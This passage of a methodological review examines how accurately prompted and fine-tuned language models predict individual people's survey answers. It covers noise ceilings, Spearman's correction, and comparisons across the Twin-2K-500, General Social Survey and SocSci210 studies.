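Peng and colleagues asked each question only once, so Ahn and colleagues had to use the 61.2% stable share from Twin-2K-500. On that assumption, GPT-4.1 captured 9.0% of the person-by-item signal in the new studies. If the stable share were only 40%, the same predictions would have captured about 16%. GPT-4.1 missed most of the signal under either assumption, but the exact percentage depends on the stable share, which nobody has measured for those questions.

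### Why the ceiling on correlation is 0.78

The correlation between people's first and second deviations is 414/677, or 0.612, which is the stable share. The highest possible correlation between a model's predictions and the answers is above 0.612.

Imagine a perfect predictor that gives the stable part of every deviation, with no noise. Its covariance with the answers is 414, its standard deviation is √414, and the standard deviation of the answers is √677. The correlation is

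414 ÷ (√414 × √677) = √(414/677) = √0.612 = 0.782

The retest correlation, 0.612, is a ceiling for R². The ceiling for the correlation between predictions and choices is its square root, or about 0.78. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives the same rule in general form.

The two limits differ because a retest compares two noisy answers, while with a perfect predictor only the person's answer is noisy. A person's earlier answer therefore explains only 0.612², or 37%, of the variance in later deviations, compared with 61% for the perfect predictor.

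Mixing up the two limits makes models look better than they are. Suppose a model's predictions correlate with the answers at 0.40. The model has reached 0.40/0.782, or 51%, of the maximum correlation, and it explains 0.40²/0.612, or 26%, of the stable variance. Mistakenly dividing 0.40 by 0.612 gives 65% of the maximum correlation. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (van Bree and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that estimate ceilings by comparing one half of the data with the other, and found that this mistaken interpretation was the most common one.

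The gap between the retest and the perfect predictor is even clearer in squared error. If the item mean's error is 1, the perfect predictor's is 0.388. Using a person's earlier answer as the prediction doubles that error to 0.776, because both answers contain noise. So when less than half of the variance in deviations is stable, the item mean predicts a person's next answer better than their last answer does. Most Twin-2K-500 items are close to this 50% threshold, with stable shares of about 52% or 53%.

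Retest agreement is a benchmark that a good predictor could exceed. If a man's settled opinion is 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, he might still answer 3 a quarter of the time, 4 half of the time and 5 a quarter of the time. His answers on two occasions will then be identical 37.5% of the time, while a model that always predicts 4 will be right 50% of the time.

### Ceilings for shared judgements

In neuroscience and vision research, researchers often use the average of the other participants to help set the ceiling rather than the floor. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six neural networks with 864 people's judgements of how alike pairs of faces looked. It included a predictor made from the judgements of all the other participants who saw the same faces, to measure how much the networks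 could still improve.

Each network gave one ranking of the faces, whoever was judging, so the best it could do was match the judgement that people share. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) explains why such studies report two limits. Comparing each participant with an average that includes them gives a figure that is too high, and leaving them out gives one that is too low, because the average then rests on less data.

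A ceiling based on agreement between people treats their differences as noise, but a model must predict those differences to predict individuals. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports ratings of how safe a street looks in a photograph. The reliability of the average rating was 0.525, but that of a single rating was only 0.138. Each person may still have rated consistently, with some finding dark streets frightening and others not, but only repeated ratings from the same people could show this. A researcher who wants to predict individuals therefore can't take the ceiling from agreement between people.

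### Correcting a correlation for noise

The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how to estimate what a correlation would be without measurement noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of predictions × reliability of answers)

Reliability here means the stable share of the variance. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast, explains why the formula works. Independent errors cancel out of the covariance on average, but they add to the variances in the correlation's denominator, so they pull the observed correlation towards zero.

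If a model always gives the same prediction for the same prompt, its predictions have a reliability of 1, and only the human answers need correcting. For the Twin-2K-500 twins, the observed correlation between deviations is √0.0528, or 0.23. Dividing by 0.782 gives 0.29, an estimate of how closely the predictions follow people's stable deviations. Squaring this shows that the twins explain about 9% of the stable variance. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) uses the same rule when predicting which problems a language model will get better at during training.

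Models that choose their answers partly at random add noise. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity* (2026) allows for this by setting the ceiling at the square root of the product of human and model reliability. If a twin's predicted deviations correlated at 0.80 between runs, the ceiling would fall from 0.78 to √(0.612 × 0.80), or 0.70. In the new studies, GPT-4.1's de-meaned R² was 3.05% at the default setting and 4.44% with randomness turned down to zero, and randomness probably explains much of the difference. Correcting for it estimates what the average of many runs would achieve. Someone who plans to use a single run should leave the correction out, because their predictions will include the noise.

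Spearman's formula relies on assumptions that surveys can easily break. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation* shows that it holds when errors add to the true values and are unrelated to one another, and that other kinds of error need other formulas. If the retest comes so soon that people remember and repeat their first answers, the ceiling is too high and the correction too small. If it comes so late that people have changed their minds, the ceiling is too low and the correction too large. The persona may also be based on information collected on the same day as the answers the model has to predict. A bad mood can then affect both, so the model can predict part of what the formula treats as unpredictable.

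Similar problems affect ceilings in brain research. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, analysed the common estimation methods mathematically and found that each can underestimate the true ceiling in some settings, for instance when the underlying response changes between repetitions. A model that seems to have reached the ceiling may therefore still have room to improve.

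The correction can also be unstable in small samples. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulated realistic experiments in which the true correlation was 0.80. The corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1.

A corrected correlation needs a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the reliability, and *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* gives a formula for one. Suppose a study asks 50 people one question twice and finds a retest correlation of 0.40, and a model's predictions correlate with the answers at 0.30. The corrected correlation is 0.30/√0.40, or 0.47. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.90, so the study can hardly distinguish a nearly useless model from an excellent one. In Twin-2K-500, with more than 2,000 people and 49 items, uncertainty about the reliability makes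 almost no difference.

### Dividing by the retest

Many studies of digital twins use a simpler adjustment:

normalised accuracy = model's accuracy ÷ accuracy of people's own earlier answers

A value of 1 means the model predicts people's answers as well as people reproduce their own answers. *Synthetic Personalities* lists the best-known results. On the General Social Survey, the simulations by Park and colleagues scored 0.83 when built from interviews and 0.86 when built from interviews and survey answers. The Twin-2K-500 twins scored 0.88 in their creators' own evaluation.

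Dividing a model's score by people's own retest score is a reasonable way to avoid blaming the model for their inconsistency, but it doesn't set a floor, the baseline for judging the model's score. Park and colleagues' simulations using only demographics scored 0.74 on this measure, so using interviews instead raised the score by only 0.09.

Ahn and colleagues' figures for Twin-2K-500 include the floor, so they allow a direct comparison:

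| Predictor | Accuracy | Divided by the retest | Share of the gap from item mean to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twins | 72.65 | 89.0% | −48% |
| Item mean | 75.56 | 92.6% | 0% |
| People's own earlier answers | 81.63 | 100% | 100% |

The last column comes from subtracting the item mean's accuracy before dividing:

(72.65 − 75.56) ÷ (81.63 − 75.56) = −2.91 ÷ 6.07 = −0.48

The twins scored 2.91 points below a predictor that gives everyone the same answer, while people's own earlier answers scored 6.07 points above it. The twins' 89% therefore doesn't mean that they nearly matched the people they simulate.

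The share of the gap also has weaknesses. Because the gap is only 6.07 points, a one-point change in the twins' accuracy changes the share by 16 percentage points. If people answer some questions very inconsistently, the retest can score below the item mean, which makes the share meaningless. The share can also exceed 100%, because people's earlier answers contain noise. In the squared-error figures above, the item mean has an error of 1, the retest 0.776 and the perfect predictor 0.388, so a perfect predictor would reduce the error 2.7 times as much as the retest does.

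## How well prompted models predict specific people's survey answers

The two teams that have run the largest tests of whether a prompted model can predict particular people's answers drew different conclusions. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins barely improved on simple demographic profiles and warned against using them yet. Park and colleagues found that interviews and survey records made predictions of political and social attitudes much more accurate. These results are compatible once we consider what each team asked its model to predict.

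### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues, a group of 23 social scientists, designed 19 studies in their own fields, on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods, hiring algorithms and misinformation. They preregistered 164 outcomes before collecting any data. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 members of the Twin-2K-500 panel took part in one or more of the studies. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions as each participant, given either no persona, only the participant's demographics, or the participant's full record.

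The last column of the table comes from Ahn and colleagues, who rescored the released predictions for 133 of the outcomes, using the runs with randomness set to zero.

| Persona | Accuracy | Across-person correlation | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 | – |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 | 0.10% |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 | 2.19% |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 | 4.44% |

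Giving the model people's full records instead of just their demographics raised accuracy by only 0.002, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.37), but it doubled the de-meaned R². The extra answers helped the model tell people apart, which accuracy hardly reflects. Even so, the full records left more than 95% of the variance in people's deviations from the mean unexplained. Peng and colleagues compare their correlation of 0.197 to the one between height and intelligence.

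The twins' average answer also differed from the participants' average by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome, roughly the error to expect from estimating that average by surveying eight to ten people.

Changing the model or prompt made little difference. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, and none beat GPT-4.1. In Ahn and colleagues' rescoring, the other models' de-meaned R² ranged from 2.19% to 3.44%. When Toubia and colleagues first tested twins on the original Twin-2K-500 questions, more than a dozen combinations of model, prompt and persona format had similar accuracy.

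Performance varied more between kinds of question. Correlations were higher for cognitive tasks, attitudes to technology, and outcomes about conflict or personality. They were lower for political outcomes and for questions with a socially desirable answer, which the twins tended to give.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also described five ways the twins differed from people. They did this after seeing the data, so these findings are more exploratory than the scores above.

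Peng and colleagues call the first problem insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full-record twins' answers were on average 0.175 away from those of the model with no persona and 0.252 away from those of the people they were meant to represent. Peng and colleagues propose that a good twin should be closer to its person than to the model with no persona.

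Even a perfect twin can fail this test. Suppose the generic model predicts exactly the item mean, and a perfect twin predicts the stable part of each person's answer. The twin's squared distance from the generic model is then the stable share of the variance, and its squared distance from the person is the noise. So the twin passes only if more than half of the variance in people's deviations from the item mean is stable, which is barely true for many Twin-2K-500 questions and may not be true for the new ones.

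The evidence for stereotyping is similar. The predictions of twins given full records differed by only 0.132 from those of twins given only demographics, so hundreds of extra answers changed the predictions surprisingly little.

The twins' answers also showed ideological biases. Compared with their human counterparts' answers, they expressed more trust in people and their fairness, more willingness to pay taxes for other people's healthcare, and more acceptance of hiring algorithms. They also rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. Errors like these shift the average answer, so a researcher could correct them with a small human sample.

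The twins were also hyper-rational. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly and did not show some well-known biases. But when Peng and colleagues tested the tendency to stick with a default option, the twins showed it strongly in a famous version of the experiment, though not in a newly designed one. This is probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the famous version.

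The remaining distortion, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias, is that twins predict some social groups better than others. Interpreting this gap requires comparing it with how consistently people in each group answer, which Park and colleagues' data make possible.

### Two hours of interview

For their November 2026 revision, Park and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate their 1,052 participants and scored it on 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The right-hand column puts each score on a scale where 0% is the score from always guessing the most common answer and 100% is how well participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

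| Prediction | Exact agreement | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Simulation from a short self-description | 59.7% | 2% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| *Participants two weeks later* | *79.5%* | *100%* |

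For the combined simulation, the calculation is

(72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 ÷ 20.2 = 0.67

The model closed about two thirds of the gap when given the most detailed persona, and about a twentieth when given demographics. This is strong evidence that the model can predict individual people's answers.

By the measure behind the 2024 version's well-known figure of 85%, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the revised data.

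Two facts affect how much weight the new result deserves. Park and colleagues preregistered the comparison between interviews and demographics, but added the survey-based and combined simulations later. Three of them also co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards.

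The amount of text seems to have little effect on agreement. Deleting a random 80% of each interview lowered agreement only from 69.4% to 67.1%. With a bullet-point summary of the interview, agreement was 68.7%, so the model was relying mostly on what people had said rather than how they said it. Peng and colleagues also found that a summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well.

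Predictions of five personality traits improved by a similar proportion. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average error was 0.65 when the model was given demographics, no better than predicting the sample mean for everyone. The error was 0.47 when the model was given the interview and survey answers. When participants took the test again, their scores differed from their first scores by an average of 0.30.

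The richer personas did not improve accuracy in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29, compared with 0.28 for predicting each game's mean and 0.21 for using the participants' own later choices as predictions. The model's default behavior explains part of this. In the trust game, a player decides how much money to send to a partner, who receives three times that amount and can send some back. Participants sent 68% of their money on average, while the model sent 50% with no persona and between 51% and 59% with the five personas.

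Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions in the simulated sample as a whole. Most shrank by about half when the model had interviews and survey answers instead of demographics.

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Distance between answer distributions, in scale steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
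| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Variance that a single dimension explains | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Excess of profit-maximising choices in the games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

The model still simulates people as too consistent in their opinions. A real conservative may well hold several liberal opinions, but the simulated conservatives held too few. The simulated experimental effects are also still almost five times too large, so the simulations remain a poor basis for deciding how many participants a study needs.

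The simulations did better than Peng and colleagues' twins on the test of individuation. Simulations given only demographics agreed with the generic model on 75% of answers and with the actual person on 61%. Simulations given both interviews and survey answers agreed with the person on 73%, with the generic model on 64%, and with a simulation built only from that person's demographics on 69%. Simulations given only the interview agreed slightly more often with the demographics-only simulation than with the person.

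### Who is predicted worst

Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, or moderate religious attendance. They suggest that the model's training text represents these groups better. But people in some groups may also answer less consistently, which would make them harder for any model to predict.

Park and colleagues could check this because their participants answered twice. The table gives the difference in agreement between the best- and worst-predicted groups, in percentage points. The last column gives the same difference for how well people reproduced their own answers.

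| Grouping | Demographics | Interview and survey | Participants' own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Race | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Gender | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

With the richer persona, none of the gaps in accuracy between groups is larger than the gap in how consistently people in those groups answered. Among the education and income groups, the simulations were least accurate for people without a high school degree and people with household incomes under $10,000, whose answers also changed most between the two occasions. Much of the apparent bias against them may therefore be noise in their answers. The education figures are uncertain, though, because only about 24 participants had not finished high school.

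The studies disagree about political moderates. Peng and colleagues' twins predicted their answers relatively well, but Park and colleagues' combined simulations were least accurate for them. The different scoring methods may explain this. Peng and colleagues measured the distance between prediction and answer, which favours people who choose the middle of the scale, while Park and colleagues counted exact matches. To claim that a model is unfair to a group, researchers need both a retest for that group and a score that does not reward middling answers.

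### Current opinions and changed circumstances

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can predict both what a person thinks now and how that person would respond to a new situation. A chatbot interviewed participants about healthcare, surveillance cameras or zoning (the rules on what people may build where), and the researchers kept data from 54 people who passed their quality checks.

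In one task, the model had to say whether a given consideration made the person more or less favourable to a policy. In the other, it had to predict answers about changed circumstances. For example, how would you feel about surveillance cameras if the footage were kept for only two days and checked only after a problem? Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 10, and a prediction within 2 points counted as correct. (On five-point questions it had to be within 1 point.)

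The study's most informative results came when the researchers changed the interview given to GPT-4o. For the test with another person's interview, they reported detailed results only for changed circumstances.

| Information given to the model | Current opinions | Changed circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| Another person's interview, same topic | – | 39.3% |
| The person's own interview, another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
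| The person's own interview, same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| *The person two weeks later* | *84.8%* | *85.7%* |

Giving the model a person's own interview on the same topic as the questions helped a lot, and giving it someone else's did not, so the model was using information about the individual. But the person's interview on a different topic, such as cameras when the questions were about zoning, was almost useless for predicting their current opinions.

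The published example suggests why the right topic helps so much. The participant says that people will oppose a surveillance system that can't be trusted. The model then has to predict whether greater reliability would increase the participant's support, which requires little more than careful reading.

Every model found it harder to predict answers under changed circumstances. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 68.6%, and longer interviews hardly helped. The models had most difficulty recognising whether an opinion would change at all. On healthcare, GPT-4o got this right only 49% of the time, but in a separate test of which way opinions would move, it was right in 89% of cases.

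The sample was small, and only 13 people took the retest. Li and colleagues also lack a strong baseline. Always giving the majority answer produced a larger average error on changed circumstances than random guessing did (2.54 against 1.88 points), so beating it proves little. The comparisons between interviews are more trustworthy because they hold the questions and the model constant.

In other tests, including Jia and colleagues' study of the Dutch panel, personas also helped but left a lot unexplained. Ahn and colleagues cite a test by Stojanov and colleagues in which the mean across-person correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, depending on the persona, and another by Wang and colleagues with a median of 0.028.

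*Synthetic Personalities* concludes from its German household data that firms can build twins about as good as the published ones from records they already hold, without commissioning special interviews or surveys. That is probably right, but some of those published twins were less accurate than predicting the mean answer to each item.

### Why the results look so different

Peng and colleagues' results differ from Park and colleagues' partly because the two studies calculate correlations differently. Peng and colleagues point out that the high correlations in Park and colleagues' interview study are across questions, while their own are across people. For personality traits, the interview simulations' correlation was 0.83 across each person's five traits, but only 0.56 across people within each trait.

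Still, 0.56 is far above 0.197. Trait scores are easier to predict than single answers because each one averages about nine questions, which cancels some of the noise. But the combined simulations also reached an across-person correlation of 0.64 on survey questions with ordered answers. Park and colleagues estimated that correlation with a method that assumes a continuous opinion behind each answer, which usually gives higher values than an ordinary correlation. Even so, the difference between the studies is too large for scoring alone to explain.

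Noise can't explain the twins' low correlation either. Even if only 40% of the variance in deviations were stable in Peng and colleagues' studies, a perfect predictor would have a correlation of √0.40, or 0.63, with people's answers. The twins' correlation would still be less than a third of that.

The difference in results probably isn't due to Claude Opus 5.5 being much newer than GPT-4.1. Park and colleagues ran the same tests with GPT-4o, an older model from 2024, and the interview and survey answers raised its agreement by 12.1 points over demographics, compared with 12.4 points for Opus 5.5. GPT-4o's combined simulations scored about 68.3%, which covers 45% of the gap between the most common answer and the retest.

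The older model also showed the encouraging pattern. The newer model raised agreement by about 4 points regardless of persona, partly because its answers were more consistent. GPT-4o gave the same answer twice on only 79% of questions, and after the researchers corrected the correlations for each model's inconsistency, they could not distinguish the two models on the General Social Survey. None of these studies tested Opus 5.5 on Peng and colleagues' questions, so a newer model might do better there, but the results with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro give no particular reason to expect it.

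The interview simulations beat the demographic ones by 9 points overall, and by 5 points on the 58.6% of survey questions that the interviews neither answered nor clearly implied. Those questions therefore contribute about 3 points of the overall lead. By this rough calculation, two thirds of the interview's benefit comes from questions whose answers the participant had already stated or clearly implied.

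This makes the interview result less impressive as prediction, but doesn't fully explain it. The simulations built from survey answers were just as accurate overall, although the answer rarely appeared outright in their records. But it was either stated or implied there for 54.8% of the questions.

The results probably differ mainly because some personas contain information closer to the question than others, as the large number of implied answers suggests. The General Social Survey asks many questions about a limited set of subjects, so a person's other answers reveal a good deal about the one left out, whereas Peng and colleagues asked their participants about things that the earlier record barely covered.

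Ahn and colleagues found the same contrast within Twin-2K-500, where the people, personas and model were the same for all questions. The table compares ten questions about whether participants supported particular policies with 29 questions outside the policy task. The figures in the first two columns are percentages of the variance in deviations.

| Questions | Person-by-item signal available | Recovered by the twins | Share recovered |
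|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 13.4 | 24% |
| The 29 other questions | 49.7 | 0.4 | 0.8% |

People's answers to the policy questions and to the other questions contained about the same amount of stable, question-specific signal. The twins recovered a quarter of it for the policy questions and almost none for the others. A persona that includes someone's party and ideology is a good guide to whether they support a tax, but it is little help in predicting how they will estimate a quantity or judge a gamble.

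The contrast does not show whether the records lack the relevant information or the language model fails to use it. To help answer this, we can look at decision-tree models, a standard machine-learning technique, which both teams trained on some participants' records and answers to a question, then used to predict the other participants' answers. On the General Social Survey, this reached 72.6% agreement, which closes 66% of the gap between guessing the most common answer and participants' agreement with their own answers on a retest. On the new studies by Peng and colleagues, with up to 650 participants to train on, the correlation between predicted and actual answers stayed below 0.29.

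The same kind of simple model did well in one setting and poorly in the other. This is strong evidence that much of the difference comes from the questions and the records, not from how well a particular language model imitates a person.

Still, the twins predicted answers less well than their records allow, as Ahn and colleagues' regression showed. In the new studies, the twins matched tree models trained on about 180 people's answers in correlation, but only those trained on about 75 people's answers in accuracy. Park and colleagues' simulations came closer to the tree models. They were 3.3 points behind when given only survey answers, and matched the tree models when also given the interviews.

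The kind of self-report matters for the same reason. The next table shows Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, for four kinds of question in the General Social Survey.

| Questions | Demographics | Interview | Survey answers | Both | Participants' retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and votes | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
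| Self-descriptions | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Facts and behaviours | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Interviews help models more in predicting facts about people's lives and how they see themselves, because people talk about these things when asked for their life story. Attitudes are easier to predict from a person's other survey answers, which already include many attitudes.

The persona needs information that separates people who give one answer from those who give another, and information on the same subject as the question may not do that. Peng and colleagues' correlations were lower for political outcomes than for others, even though the record included party and ideology. One of their studies asked what participants thought of people who donate to both political parties, and it isn't obvious how a Republican and a Democrat would differ on that.

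This makes the results hard to apply to marketing, where firms want to predict how customers will react to things they have never seen. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) notes that little is known about how digital twins perform with new advertisements and product claims. An interview about someone's life may be as little help in predicting their reaction to a shampoo slogan as it was in predicting their choices in the economic games.

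The games come closest to a controlled comparison because the participants, interviews and model were the same as for the General Social Survey, but the result was the opposite. The transcripts gave the model a basis for inferring how a person would play in only 5.5% of cases. Within each game, the interview simulations distinguished between people less well than Peng and colleagues' twins did in the new studies. The participants' retest shows that the differences between generous and selfish players were stable, but two hours of conversation about their lives did not reveal them.

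## Whether training on human answers improves individual prediction

The prompted twins and simulations had a long record of each person but no examples of how anyone had answered the question they were predicting. Researchers can supply such examples by training a predictor on human answers. The gain can be large, but almost all the evidence for it comes from predictors that learned from other people's answers to the same question.

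### What each method learns from

Fine-tuning adjusts a language model's weights to make people's real answers more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the researcher gives the model a persona and a question, then lowers the negative log-likelihood of that person's answer. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The same weights handle every question, so a fine-tuned model could in principle apply what it has learned to questions outside its training.

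A regression or decision-tree model uses a table with one row per person and learns, separately for each question, how a person's record relates to their answer. It might learn that people who go to church every week tend to rate one item low and another high. Because it doesn't use the text of the question, it can't learn to predict answers to a question nobody has answered.

Output correction estimates the errors in a language model's predictions and adjusts for them without changing the model. Suppose 50 people rate a product at 4.2 on average, and the model's predictions for them average 5.0. Subtracting 0.8 from every prediction, including those for people outside the sample, corrects the item's mean. Neither this shift nor shrinking or stretching the predictions changes how people rank, so the correlation across people stays the same. A correction can improve the ranking only if it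 uses more information about each person, such as their record or another model's prediction.

### Twins trained on people's earlier answers

Two of the teams that built digital twins from Twin-2K-500 also released fine-tuned versions. Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reproduce participants' answers to the original survey, then had it predict their answers in the 19 new studies, which the training data did not include. Toubia and colleagues lightly fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 500 personas and tested it on the original survey's held-out questions.

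Ahn and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with its untuned version on the same people and questions. The last two rows are percentages of the variance in people's deviations.

| Measure | GPT-4.1, new studies: untuned → tuned | GPT-4.1-mini, original survey: untuned → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of predictions, relative to people's | 63% → 93% | 58% → 72% |
| Correlation of predicted and human item means | 0.78 → 0.59 | 0.70 → 0.29 |
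| Average error in item means, out of 100 | 8.6 → 20.3 | 11.5 → 11.8 |
| Person signal recovered | 1.55 → 2.22 | 1.99 → 0.89 |
| Person-by-item signal recovered | 4.31 → 1.71 | 5.67 → 0.52 |

After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1's answers varied almost as much as people's, which would look like a success if only distributions were checked. But the model recovered less than half as much of what is specific to a person and a question.

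A rough calculation from these figures suggests that nearly all the variation fine-tuning added to GPT-4.1's predictions was unrelated to people's answers. Multiplying the spread by the square root of the recovered share gives the average rise in the prediction when a person's answer rises. When someone's answer was 10 points above what their general tendency would suggest, GPT-4.1's prediction was about 1.3 points higher before fine-tuning and 1.2 points higher afterwards, so the model responded to individual differences about as much as before. GPT-4.1-mini's response shrank from about 1.4 points to 0.5.

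GPT-4.1 followed instructions less well after fine-tuning, so some of the damage may come from the format of its output. In a version that forced the output into a fixed format, the error in item means was only 9.5 points, compared with 8.7 for the untuned model at the same randomness setting. The individual predictions were still worse, with a de-meaned R² of 1.85% compared with 3.05%.

These two attempts used different training methods, and Toubia and colleagues don't report which participants they trained on or what loss they minimised. The two results show that fine-tuning on survey answers can make individual predictions worse, but not that it always does.

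### Training on 170 experiments and testing on 40

Kolluri and colleagues assembled a much larger test, SocSci210, in 2025 from 210 social science experiments with more than 400,000 participants. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 170 of the experiments and held out the other 40. They called the resulting models Socrates and released one trained with supervised fine-tuning and one with preference optimisation.

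Ahn and colleagues ran both models, along with an untuned GPT-4o-mini, and computed the de-meaned R².

| Model | 170 training experiments | 40 held-out experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates, supervised fine-tuning | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Socrates, preference optimisation | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, untuned | 1.50% | 1.77% |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the model a fivefold advantage over the untuned model on experiments used in training, but made it worse than the untuned model on held-out experiments. Preference optimisation brought a smaller gain on the training experiments and matched the untuned model on the held-out ones. The untuned model did slightly better on the held-out experiments than on the others, so the held-out ones were not simply harder to predict.

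The supervised model also predicted the average answer to each question less well in the held-out experiments. Across questions, its average predictions correlated with the human averages at 0.91 in the training experiments but only 0.50 in the held-out ones. Much of what it had learned was evidently specific to particular questions.

The 7.57% probably overstates how well the model would predict new participants, even in a familiar experiment, because the scored answers may include ones it was trained on. The table also can't show how much Qwen2.5-14B gained or lost from its training, because the comparison is with a different model, GPT-4o-mini. A fair test would run the original Qwen on the same 40 experiments.

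A smaller test of transfer supports the same conclusion. Peng and colleagues built twins on Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on choices in psychology experiments, and found a de-meaned R² of 0.20%, compared with 0.18% for Llama itself.

### When other people have answered the question

Park and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models an easier task because they held out people but not questions. Each model was trained on about 840 participants' answers to every question in its test, but not on answers from the person it was predicting.

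The training adjusted only a small set of weights added to Qwen3.5-27B, equal to 0.43% of the model's size. Each training example contained a participant's interview and survey answers, except the answers to be predicted. The table shows how often predictions matched participants' answers to the 150 General Social Survey questions. It also shows how much of the gap the predictions closed between always choosing the most common answer (59.3%) and participants' agreement with their own earlier answers when retested (79.5%).

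| Predictor | Information about the person | Agreement | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen | demographics | 62.2% | 14% |
| Untuned Qwen | interview and survey answers | 69.0% | 48% |
| Decision trees | demographics and survey answers | 72.6% | 66% |
| Prompted Claude Opus 5.5 | interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 79% |

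Training raised Qwen's agreement by 6.2 points, to above that of a much stronger model that was only prompted. This is the best result for individual prediction in any of these studies. The fine-tuned Qwen's answers had 90% of the human spread, close to the fine-tuned GPT-4.1's 93%, so models with nearly the same spread can differ greatly in how well they predict individuals.

But the same training helped little when the model was given only people's demographics. It was trained on just as many answers to each question, so it could learn which answer was most common and how answers differed by age, sex, race, party and ideology. It still scored only 2.9 points higher than always predicting the most common answer. The rest of the gain requires a record of the person that is relevant to the question.

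The economic games show this more clearly because the fine-tuned model had both the rich record and other people's choices in the same games. It still predicted nearly the same answer for almost everyone. In the trust game, it predicted that participants would send 90% of the money on average, but they sent 68%. Its average error was 0.24, lower than the prompted simulations' 0.29, but it did not distinguish generous players from selfish ones. When a person's record contains little information about a choice, training a model to assign high probability to people's real answers does little to make its predictions vary from person to person.

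On the personality test, fine-tuning raised Qwen's across-question correlation from 0.71 to 0.84. The best result from prompting alone was slightly higher, at 0.86 with Claude Opus 5.5.

### Simple models as competitors

Regressions and decision trees are cheap to run, so a fine-tuned language model should have to beat them. The twins built from Twin-2K-500 don't. The next table gives the de-meaned R² of three kinds of predictor that had the same people's records to draw on. (The fine-tuned twin in the last column covers 1,557 of the participants.)

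| Predictor | New studies | Original survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned twin | 2.31% | 0.89% |
| Prompted twin | 4.44% | 5.28% |
| Ridge regression | 9.00% | 15.35% |

The ridge regression by Ahn and colleagues used other people's answers to each target question, so it is a fair comparison only when such answers are available. Even with them, it leaves most of the predictable variation unexplained. In the original survey, 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable, and the regression explained about a quarter of that stable variance.

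Whether a researcher should train a simple model or prompt a language model depends largely on how many people have answered the question. Park and colleagues trained their decision trees on samples of different sizes.

| People who answered the target question | Agreement of decision trees | Share of the gap from most common answer to retest |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 57.6% | −8% |
| 50 | 60.9% | 8% |
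| 100 | 66.9% | 38% |
| 200 | 69.8% | 52% |
| 400 | 71.2% | 59% |
| 841 | 72.6% | 66% |

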